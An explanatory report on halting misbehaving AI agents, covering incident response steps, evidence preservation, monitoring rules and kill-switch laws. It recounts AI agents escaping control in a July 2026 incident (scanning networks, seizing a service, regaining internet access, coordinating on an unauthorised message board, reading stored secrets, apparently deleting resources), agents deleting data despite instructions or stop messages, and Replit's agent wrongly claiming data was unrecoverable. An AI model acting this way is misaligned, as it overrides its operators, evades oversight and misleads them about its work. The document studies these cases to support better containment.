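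The SEC doesn't explain why the team removed the code, but they probably blamed the new release, which was a sensible guess but wrong. Their rollback could only work if that guess was right, whereas cutting the servers' connection to the market would have stopped the trades whichever server or piece of code was at fault. This difference answers a possible objection to early containment, that Knight's engineers added to the losses by acting before they knew the cause.

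The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight had no procedure for halting the system that malfunctioned, although some strategies in one of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown. Disconnecting the system wouldn't have undone the trades already made, and customers' orders would have needed another route. But the eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the system ran, so stopping it after five minutes would probably have prevented most of the loss. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

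Starting at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the old function, a clue to the cause. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. A rule to disconnect when trading looked abnormal would have worked even if nobody had opened the emails.

Rolling back is safe only when the older version can handle today's requests. Knight's older version couldn't, because customers had begun sending a new kind of order. An operator who rolls back on a guess should watch the rate of harm for the next few minutes and stop more of the system if the rate doesn't fall.

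### How OpenAI responded before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before and during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The agents were running in research evaluations, so pausing them would have delayed research but not interrupted production traffic. The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
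| 27 June | An alarm reported scanning of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to a test of the agents' hacking skills, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | After heavy agent activity had crashed a shared software service, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
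| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents regained access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A new alarm sounded at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocked the test completely and connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach |

On 27 June, responders had traced the scanning to a particular test, so they already knew part of the cause. But knowing which agents set off an alarm doesn't show that they are harmless. Scanning may have looked normal in a test of hacking skills, which would have made the alarm easier to dismiss. Pausing the run would have caused little disruption compared with the harm that agents loose on a network could do, so even a modest suspicion would have met the threshold. A pause might not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI could have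 restarted the test a few days later without learning anything more, and the agents later got out by a different route.

The 5 July shutdown worked, but it was a mistake to resume two days later after fixing only the weaknesses responders had identified. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company didn't yet understand the wider implications when it resumed. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the unauthorised message board and getting onto the internet without permission. The leaders handling the July incident didn't know that the message board existed or why the communication mattered.

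On 19 July, responders made the first stops 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alarm. In the meantime, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI then had to widen the shutdown, and by 23 July it had stopped all work involving that family of models, except for one little-used copy that it found and shut down on 29 July.

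OpenAI published its explanation of the agents' behaviour on 26 August, more than five weeks after the first stops. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found training may have inadvertently encouraged the behaviour. During one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when their tools didn't work, and some had received rewards for it. Nobody could have found this out in the hours when stopping the agents mattered most.

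### Evidence and attackers

Responders can shut down a suspect agent and still preserve evidence. On 5 July, they saved the service's storage when they took it offline. Some investigators would prefer to leave the agent running to avoid losing evidence, but that can also destroy it. On 19 July, resources that the agents had created were deleted 26 minutes before responders began to stop the runs. OpenAI's timeline lists the deletion among the agents' actions, so the agents probably did it.

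If an intruder controls the agent, stopping it also alerts the intruder, who may then hide, switch to another stolen key or do as much damage as possible. Security teams therefore sometimes want to watch first to learn how far the intruder has got. An hour of watching would cost the refund shop $9,600, and the intruder could use that hour to copy customers' data.

A partial stop alerts the intruder and leaves a way back in. OpenAI's agents weren't intruders in the usual sense, but they behaved similarly when they lost their first route to the internet and found another. If the shop suspects an intruder, it should prepare to cut every known route, then cut them all at once. This preparation is worth a few minutes' delay unless customers' money or data is leaving.

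### A 30-minute limit on doubt

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the rule the company adopted after the breach for responding to alarms its staff can't explain. Monitoring software examines agents' actions and written reasoning, and pages the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

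On 27 June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff must pause the activity after a sufficiently serious alarm unless somebody can show that nothing is wrong. If they are still arguing after half an hour, they must pause it while they settle the question.

OpenAI requires this monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. The monitoring also covers all tool use by Astra, a more capable model. The company estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down the most serious cases without waiting for people.

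The 30 minutes start when the teams receive the page, which OpenAI aims to send within 30 minutes of the monitoring software first flagging something. A harmful run could therefore continue for an hour and still satisfy both limits. That is much better than five and a half hours, but too slow for the refund shop, which would lose $9,600. Since a half-hour false stop costs the shop $660, it should send claims to the fallback as soon as the alarm sounds, then spend the 30 minutes deciding whether to bring the agent back. Deciding before stopping the agent, as OpenAI does, makes more sense where a pause is expensive and the harm during the first half hour is likely to be small.

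Staff also need good evidence before they call an alarm false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always accurately reflect its motives or goals, so an innocent explanation from the agent shouldn't be enough to clear it. The refund shop would do better to compare the payment company's records with the claims.

The rule works only if a monitor is running. OpenAI had monitors of this kind before the breach but hadn't applied them to the evaluations involved. The company says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI ran that test itself, after improving its monitoring with what it learned from the incident, so the result probably overstates the system's performance.

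### Steering the agent before stopping it

An operator could also try to steer a misbehaving agent and stop it only if that fails. The shop might add an instruction not to approve claims with an empty delivery date, or tell the agent to ask a person before paying. Customers would keep their service and the agent's unfinished work would not be lost, so the operator can try steering on very weak evidence. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4o when it changed the system prompt before rolling the model back.

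Steering works only if the agent follows instructions, and an operator who doesn't know the cause can't be sure that it will. A new instruction won't help if the fault is in the order database or if an intruder is also sending instructions. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent recognised that it shouldn't run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Some agents that read the board refused to take part, so the same messages affected agents very differently.

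Steering is a reasonable first step when the harm is small and reversible and the operator can quickly see whether it has worked. If the refund agent had only become rude to customers, the support lead could change its instructions and read the next few replies. If the agent is making wrong payments, she should first have the harness block the refund tool, because that works whether or not the agent follows instructions. She can then test the new instruction on the drafts the agent is still producing, without risking the shop's money.

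## Carrying out the stop and returning to service

Once the support lead has decided to contain the refund agent, she has about two minutes to take several steps. Taking them in a sensible order keeps more customers served and saves more evidence. The shop then has to check that the agent has stopped, correct what it did wrong, and test it before returning it to service.

### The first hour, minute by minute

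The log below follows the 16-minute containment worked out earlier. In this example, the shop has given the agent its own payment key, so suspending the key doesn't affect the website checkout. The redirect moves only new claims, so open conversations stay with the agent.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | A faulty change goes live |
| 14:10 | The payout alarm goes off |
| 14:13 | The support lead declares an incident and redirects new claims to the fallback |
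| 14:14 | She pauses the job queue |
| 14:15 | She blocks the refund and store credit tools and suspends the agent's payment key |
| 14:16 | The last payments clear, and an engineer pauses the 20 conversations still open |
| 14:18 | The engineer starts copying the logs, conversations and settings to separate storage |
| 14:25 | Staff take over the 20 conversations, and the engineer ends the agent's sessions |
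| 14:30 | The shop tells waiting customers when to expect an answer, and tells its finance team about the wrong refunds |
| 15:16 | After an hour without an unexplained refund, the support lead records the stop as confirmed |

The support lead declares the incident by posting one message where everyone on duty will see it. In the message, the lead names the person in charge and asks everyone else to leave the agent alone. Otherwise, an engineer who notices the agent's traffic falling might assume the agent has crashed and restart it.

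The next three steps follow a claim's path from customer to payment. Once new claims go to the fallback, the agent's open conversations fall from about 60 at 14:13 to 20 at 14:15. Pausing the queue holds any claims the gateway accepted before the redirect. The support lead then blocks the tools and suspends the key in case another program has a copy of it.

This order suits an alarm that may well be false, because most of the customers already talking to the agent get their answer as usual. But if the fault is real, about 4 of the 40 claims the agent finishes in those two minutes will end in a wrong refund, costing $320 in total. Blocking the tools first would prevent that loss, but it would delay those 40 claims and another 20 that reached the agent before the redirect, at a cost of $3 each, or $180 in total. The support lead should therefore block the tools first if the chance of a real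 fault is above 180/320, or about 56%. She should also do so if staff have already traced wrong refunds to a bad release, or on much weaker evidence if the agent could delete records.

*The Kill Switch* (2026), a guide from Arthur, which sells monitoring software for agents, describes a similar fault in which a reworded prompt makes a support agent approve refunds it should refer to staff. Arthur recommends starting with the least disruptive measure that works. From least to most disruptive, its options are adding a check on the agent's output, restoring the earlier prompt, blocking one tool, and halting the agent completely.

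The shop should block the refund tool first, because that works whatever the cause of the fault. It can try the two narrower measures once the payments have stopped, since both depend on knowing something about the fault. A check on refunds above a certain amount would miss most of the wrong payments, which average $80 and look like ordinary refunds. Returning to the earlier prompt takes seconds but helps only if the prompt is at fault.

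The blocked tool should return a clear refusal with an instruction to pass the claim to staff. If the tool doesn't reply, the agent may wait indefinitely or make up a result. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, partial failures lead agents to invent outputs, which other agents accept as true. A refund agent that invented a result could tell a customer that her refund had been sent when it hadn't.

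The shop writes to customers late in the sequence because it can't say anything useful until it knows which claims are waiting. If the agent is leaking customers' card details, the shop should warn them much sooner so they can block their cards.

### Saving evidence before ending the sessions

The engineer pauses the conversations, copies them and only then ends them, because anything unsaved disappears with the session. The copy should include the text the model received, each tool call and its result, the waiting jobs, and the version of every part of the agent. By 14:18 the agent can no longer pay anybody, so taking seven minutes to do this adds little risk. If the agent had found a way around the block, the engineer would need to end its sessions at once and accept losing some evidence.

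Automatic clean-up can destroy evidence too. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps, can delete a sub-agent's record and transcript after the sub-agent finishes its task. An operator should turn off automatic clean-up as soon as the incident starts.

Rolling back can also erase the record of what went wrong. On Replit, a platform for building software with an AI agent, the rollback feature reverses database changes and also resets the agent's conversation context, according to a description quoted by The Stack. Anyone who uses it to recover lost data could therefore lose the record of the commands that caused the loss, unless they copy it first.

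Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the copies. Tallam proposes audit records that reveal tampering and remain useful even if some are missing, and a prototype passed Tallam's own tests of both properties. A simpler option for the refund shop is to calculate a checksum for each file (a short code that changes if the file does) and have someone outside the engineering team keep the checksums.

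### When an agent ignores a typed stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and not to act until she told it to. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and a screenshot of the conversation. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. She typed "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it hadn't stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host".

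The account comes from Yue, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails. She says the size of her inbox triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens the earlier conversation to fit within the model's limits, and that her original instruction was lost in the process. The same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, so a drill for an agent like this needs a realistic amount of data.

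Losing the instruction explains why the deletions began, but not why her three typed stop messages failed. They probably reached the model as more text to consider, when they should have made the harness end the run. OpenClaw added "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" to the phrases that trigger a stop in a version numbered 24 February, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* also includes "stop don't do anything", so all three of her messages would now trigger a stop.

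The fix still relies on the user choosing the right words. A stop phrase has to be the whole message, so "do not do that to my inbox" would presumably go to the model as an ordinary instruction. By default, the harness passes such messages on at the next break in the model's work. OpenClaw advises users to ask the agent to end a background process, but this is unlikely to work if the agent is ignoring the user.

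The UK's NCSC advises organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Yue could reach the computer, but the refund shop's support lead may be at home, where she would need the phone login to the payment company mentioned earlier.

### Confirming the stop from outside the agent

Pressing a stop button may only send a request. In the messaging service Slack, clicking the stop button on an agent's session sends an event to the company that runs the agent. According to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*, that company's software must then stop the work, clean up and confirm to the user that it has stopped. If the software doesn't act on the event, the agent keeps running.

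A quiet dashboard can be similarly misleading. Suppose the refund shop's dashboard counts the decisions that the harness reports. The count should drop to zero after the stop, but it would also drop to zero if the harness lost its connection to the dashboard, and it would never have included a forgotten copy of the agent running elsewhere. Gulf News warns that connected services may still be processing earlier instructions while the dashboard is quiet.

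The shop should therefore check the systems the agent writes to. It should match each refund on the payment company's list since 14:16 to a decision by the fallback or a member of staff. Any refund without a match came from somewhere else. The total number of refunds isn't enough to show this, because the fallback and staff are still paying valid claims. The shop should match store credit, order changes and outgoing emails to decisions in the same way.

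Staff should also test the suspended key by requesting something harmless, such as the details of an old payment, and checking that the payment company refuses. They need to repeat this with every system that accepted the agent's credentials, because some may accept a token for hours after others have rejected it. If the payment company's record of refused requests includes one that staff didn't cause, something is still trying to use the key.

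The engineer should next list and disable every retry and scheduled job that could start the agent or resend a payment, including jobs not due until midnight. Agents often run scheduled jobs and sub-agents separately from conversations, as OpenClaw does, so work can continue while the chat is silent.

Sub-agents need their own check, because what a stop covers can depend on how the operator sends it. The rules in OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* are unusually detailed:

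- Typing "/stop" in the chat where the work began cancels the agent's active sub-agents, but the software command that stops a chat doesn't cancel them unless it names a particular run.
- Commands that the agent deliberately started in the background keep running after a stop.
- Sub-agents interrupted by a restart can resume afterwards, whereas an explicit stop is final.
- An incomplete stop produces an error, and "/stop" reports how many sub-agents it stopped and how many it failed to stop.

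Restarting the machine is a poor way to stop such an agent, because its unfinished sub-agents may restart too. The list of active sub-agents may also be incomplete, because OpenClaw by default stops counting a task as active after two hours if it can't verify what is running it. Other agents may have quite different rules, so the shop has to learn its own harness's rules during a drill.

The checks have to last long enough to catch occasional activity. Suppose a forgotten copy of the agent has its own key and pays an average of 4 claims an hour. It would pay nothing in about half of all ten-minute periods, but it would go a full hour without paying anything only about 2% of the time, so the support lead waits until 15:16. If an unexplained refund appears before then, she should widen the stop and restart the one-hour wait.

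### Correcting what the agent has already done

By 14:15 the agent has decided about 300 claims, and about 30 of them have led to wrong refunds totalling $2,400. Stopping the agent doesn't recover that money, so the shop has to sort the agent's actions into those it can cancel, those it can offset and those it can't undo.

| What the agent did | What the shop can do |
|---|---|
| Sent a refund that is still pending | Ask the payment company to cancel it |
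| Completed a wrong refund | Ask the customer to return the money, or accept the loss |
| Issued store credit by mistake | Withdraw the credit if the customer hasn't spent it |
| Changed an order record | Restore the old value, unless somebody has since made a correct change |
| Deleted an order record | Recover it from a backup or during an undo period |
| Promised a refund by email | Keep the promise or send a correction |
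| Sent a customer's details to a stranger | Warn the customer, since nobody can make the stranger forget them |

Pending payments come first because there may be only minutes to cancel them. A completed refund needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets an earlier one. If the customer sends back the $80, the shop's records will show both the refund and the repayment.

Compensating actions can also cause harm. If the shop asked all 300 customers to return the money, most of the requests would go to people who had done nothing wrong. Staff should check each claim first, and the suspect agent should have no part in the work. The shop may also decide that recovering $80 isn't worth sending a customer an awkward letter.

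Some actions have an unknown outcome, for example when the harness sent a refund request but stopped before the payment company replied. Staff should look up the payment before trying again. It also helps if the harness gives every attempt at the same refund the same reference number, because a payment company that checks these numbers will pay only once. Similarly, when an interrupted OpenClaw sub-agent resumes, it checks uncertain results before continuing, and reopening its conversation doesn't repeat the interrupted command.

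Deleted data may be recoverable even when the agent says it isn't. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database during an experiment by the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually and later said he should have challenged the agent's answer.

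The freeze failed because the agent could still write to the live database. In response, Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation is probably the most important change, since it limits the damage even when an agent ignores an instruction.

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single command also deleted the backups stored with the database, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The hosting company, Railway, first indicated it couldn't recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware, but later restored it, apparently in full.

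Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to send the deletion through Railway's API. Deletions through the API took effect immediately, with no undo option, while customers could undo deletions made on Railway's website for 48 hours. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to API deletions.

After a deletion, an operator should immediately call the company that stores the data, whatever the agent says about recovery, because any undo period may be running out. The operator should also pause any job that overwrites old backups, since last night's copy may be the only good one.

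### What the review must establish before a restart

The full incident review may take weeks, but the shop needs only some of its findings to restart the agent. The engineers have to show which change led to the wrong refunds and that their repair corrects it. They also have to know how far the fault reached, including whether other agents use the same prompt, database field or key. OpenAI hadn't established the extent of its own problem when it resumed its evaluations on 7 July 2026.

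The shop should also deal with unfinished work before the restart. Gulf News lists checking incomplete transactions, correcting records and finding out whether scheduled work is still active. It warns that restarting too early could let unresolved problems continue.

If engineers can't find the cause, the shop can still answer customers while the search continues. It can keep using last week's version, or bring the new one back in read-only mode with staff approving every refund.

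Engineers test the repair by replaying the mishandled claims with a payment tool that sends no money. Arthur's procedure is to recreate the failure, fix it, and then run the agent on stored test cases to check that old faults haven't returned. The shop would replay its 30 wrong refunds along with several hundred claims that the agent had decided correctly, because an agent that refused every claim would pass a test that used only the wrong refunds.

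Engineers should also run the test on the faulty version. If it now refuses the 30 bad claims, the test isn't reproducing the conditions of the incident, perhaps because somebody has already filled in the empty delivery dates. Engineers then have to restore the test copy to the data the agent had that afternoon.

Each claim also needs several replays, because an agent can respond differently to identical input. If the repaired agent still wrongly pays a particular claim 1 time in 5, a single replay has a 20% chance of catching the error, and ten replays have an 89% chance of catching it at least once.

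### Returning a little traffic at a time

A replay covers only claims the shop has already seen, so the agent should return to live work gradually, as Anthropic's Fable 5 did. For the first hour, the shop could send the agent 5% of new claims (60 claims) and have staff check each decision before any money goes out. This takes six people, and six of the 30 staff will be free if the fallback sends staff one claim in five, as suggested earlier.

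The shop should write down in advance what would make it stop the agent again. A reasonable limit is 3 wrong decisions among the first 60. An agent that made mistakes on 1 claim in 100, like last week's version, would reach that limit about 2% of the time. An agent that still had the original fault would reach it about 95% of the time. If the shop set the limit only after seeing the results, staff keen to finish might explain away a third mistake.

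The same limit would usually miss a milder fault. An agent that was wrong on 1 claim in 50 would reach the limit only about 12% of the time. The shop should therefore keep a running total as it raises the agent's share to 25% and then to 100%. At 25%, the agent decides 300 claims an hour, and the same six people can check one in five. They can no longer check every refund before it goes out, so the payout alarm should have a lower threshold for the first few days.

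The restart roughly reverses the order of the stop. The engineer issues a new payment key and leaves the old one suspended, so any forgotten program that still has the old key stays locked out. The agent gets its read-only tools back first, then the refund tool, then new claims, and finally the paused queue.

Before returning the agent to service, the engineer should check which scheduled jobs came due during the stop. Anthropic's general-purpose agent, Cowork, skips a scheduled task if the app is closed when the task is due, then runs it automatically when the user next opens the app (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). A refund agent that worked this way could retry a whole day's failed payments within a minute of restarting.

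Someone other than the engineer who repaired the agent should approve the restart. Gulf News points out that technical teams know how to disconnect a system, while business and risk teams know what an interruption would affect. At the refund shop, the engineer could present the replay results, the finance team could confirm that it has accounted for every payment, and the head of operations could then decide. If the third mistake comes 20 minutes into the first hour, whoever is checking decisions should be able to send the claims back to the fallback at once, without asking the head of operations.

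### Clearing the backlog

With a working fallback, the shop only has to catch up on the claims in the paused queue. If there is no fallback, every claim waits, and at 20 claims a minute an hour's halt leaves a backlog of 20 × 60 = 1,200. Claims keep arriving at that rate after the agent returns, so an agent that can handle 25 a minute reduces the backlog by only 5 a minute and takes 1,200/5 = 240 minutes, or four hours, to clear it.

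The clearing time depends heavily on spare capacity. An agent that could handle 30 claims a minute would finish in two hours, while one that could handle 21 would need 20 hours. If the agent returns at 25 claims a minute and takes the oldest first, a customer who makes a claim just after it returns will wait about 48 minutes. The shop should tell her how long the wait is, or she may send the claim again and lengthen the queue.

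Returning in stages is much harder without a fallback. If the agent takes only 5% of the usual traffic for its first hour, another 1,140 claims join the backlog, bringing it to 2,340. Clearing it takes nearly eight hours after the agent returns to full service. The shop may want to skip the trial to avoid that delay, but if the agent still had the fault, it would pay out $200 a minute in wrong refunds at 25 claims a minute, a quarter more than before the stop.

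Before the agent starts on the backlog, the shop should remove claims that staff have already settled and merge duplicates by order number. If 1 in 10 customers had sent their claim twice, about 109 of the 1,200 waiting requests would be duplicates, and the agent might pay some claims twice. The agent should also judge each claim by the date the customer sent it, so that nobody misses the returns deadline because the shop switched the agent off.

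## Legal duties to be able to stop an AI system

The refund shop has its own reason to prepare a kill switch, because it pays for every wrong refund. A company whose agent mostly harms other people has less reason to spend money on one. Lawmakers can require companies to maintain a working switch, but that requirement alone leaves each company to decide when to use it. They can also give a public authority the power to order a company to stop its agent, though the company may be unable to comply if it has no working switch.

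### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, studied how AI incidents end, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 copy held 1,480 incidents. Perez developed a set of questions from 80 of them, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately answer the questions for the other 1,400. The models judged whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether it could have been stopped. AI was only incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

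In 972 of those incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing a system afterward didn't count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez counts the incident as having no stop. The other 241 incidents ended in one of five ways.

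| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical control inside the system | 32 |

Kill switches in the narrow sense made up only 13% of the stops. This is weak evidence about how well they work, because successful stops rarely make the news. If the refund shop halted its agent after 16 minutes, the incident would probably never reach the database. The 80% figure describes publicly reported harms, so it doesn't measure the chance that a prepared stop will fail.

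Perez also found that in 340 of the 972 incidents, somebody could have used an existing stop but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but didn't exist, because legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. Among the incidents involving agents, technology was missing in 30 and authority in only 5. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only 6 involved software agents, so we can learn little from them about agents like the refund shop's.

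The coding has weaknesses too. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez resolved the disagreements with personal rulings and rules fixed in advance. Perez also reread 24 deliberately hard incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the answer in 5. The error rate for the whole set is probably lower, but the two models can clearly make the same mistake.

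The finding about legal authority depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez had the models classify deepfakes and similar AI-made content spread through platforms as legal gaps, reasoning that victims mainly lacked a legal way to get the material removed. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those cases counted as technical gaps, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%. The finding that most incidents had no stop depends less on coding choices. Perez's tie-breaking rule favoured recording a stop, and resolving the contested cases the other way raises the share of incidents without a stop to about 86%.

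### Seven binding rules out of forty

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in seven. Only three of these cover stopping a system while it is running: Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, the EU AI Act and an older Korean law, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The other four (a second Korean law, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act) deal mainly with ending a service or a customer's use of it. The California law, for instance, requires a supplier to cancel a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to mark its output as AI-made.

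Under Korea's informatization law, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company could receive a valid request and have no way to carry it out.

Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also require a suspension. Perez considers this the most complete allocation of responsibility in any national law surveyed.

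Perez examined policy frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that none fills the legal gap by requiring the developer to build a way to interrupt a running system.

### The EU's stop button

The EU AI Act's main duties to be able to stop an AI system apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider (the company that supplies the system) to build into a high-risk system a stop button or similar procedure that lets the person overseeing it bring it to "a halt in a safe state".

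Article 26(5) applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend that use and tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. It must act on suspicion, even if it doesn't know the cause and can't prove that anyone has suffered harm. But deployers have no independent way to inspect the model, as Perez points out, so they have to form that suspicion largely from the supplier's own instructions and account of the system.

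The Act doesn't define a safe state. If an employer stops a recruitment agent after it has wrongly rejected 40 of 100 applicants, the software is idle, but the 40 rejections stand and the other 60 applicants are still waiting. The Act doesn't specify which part of an agent to stop or what to preserve, and whether the agent has halted safely depends on both.

No public authority can use the stop button. National authorities can order a supplier to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, which can include disabling it, and can give the supplier up to 15 working days to comply. The European Commission can require a supplier to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are better suited to removing a product that a company refuses to fix than to quickly stopping an agent that is doing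 harm.

The duty to provide a way to stop a high-risk system can also pass to a company that is less able to stop it. A business that puts its own name on such a system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider under the Act. The original developer may still run the underlying model. It must then cooperate with the new provider and give it technical access to help show that the system meets the rules, but it has no specific duty to help stop the system.

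Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### A more specific rule for trading algorithms

EU financial law has required a kill switch since 2018. Under Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it connects to. The regulation calls this "kill functionality", and it must cover orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients.

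The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. It can then cancel one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest. If it can't tell which algorithm is at fault, it must still be able to cancel all its orders.

A similar rule for the refund shop would require it to be able to immediately cancel any or all pending refunds at every payment company it uses, and to know which version of the agent requested each one. An engineer could test that in an afternoon, but testing whether an agent had reached a "safe state" would be much harder.

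The trading rule is easier to write than one for AI agents because an unexecuted order is clearly defined and a trading venue can remove it. An agent may have sent an email, changed a database and handed a task to another agent, and no single command cancels all three. Article 12 leaves completed trades in place. Cancelling orders doesn't stop a faulty algorithm from sending more, so the firm also has to block new ones. Lawmakers could still borrow the requirement to trace every action to its source, which would help with any kind of agent.

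### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. It contains both a duty and a power. Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the text of the bill, gives the Department of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to issue rules requiring companies to maintain the capability to take four measures:

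1. stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output
2. terminate users' access
3. suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use
4. shut the system down

According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. The refund shop would be exempt, but its model supplier might be covered. The four measures act mainly on the model and access to it, so the shop would still have to block its own payment tool and deal with refunds already sent.

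Homeland Security could order a company to act after a "covered incident". These include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell the company to limit access or disable one capability. The company would operate the kill switch itself, and the government would have no direct access to its servers.

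Congressman Ted Lieu argues that AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs clear authority to shut down a model that goes rogue. In Lieu's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, Moran argues that AI should keep advancing but people must remain able to control it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a power quickly enough to end a cyberattack. The Hugging Face incident supports him. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended, so Homeland Security wouldn't have known which company to order to stop. A duty to maintain a switch could still have helped, because OpenAI's staff had earlier alarms to act on.

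Thierer also warns that companies that might have competed on safety would instead meet only the government's minimum standard. That could happen, but Perez's review of company policies suggests that competition hasn't yet produced a commitment to build the switch. Thierer is concerned about misuse too. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June shows that the government can already bring about a stop through export controls, without publishing its reasons. The bill would at least set out triggers and a way to challenge an order.

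As of early October, the bill was with a House subcommittee. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the House would break after the week of 14 September and return after the midterm elections.

### The Senate, California and the UK

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has a simpler bill. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, according to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026). The Senate therefore hasn't voted on the bill itself.

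Paul argued that such an open-ended requirement could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools that analyse prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy refused, saying another study could delay action. The House bill's cost and revenue thresholds exclude small developers, which addresses part of Paul's objection. But a prescription tool may run on a large company's model and fail when that company shuts the model down.

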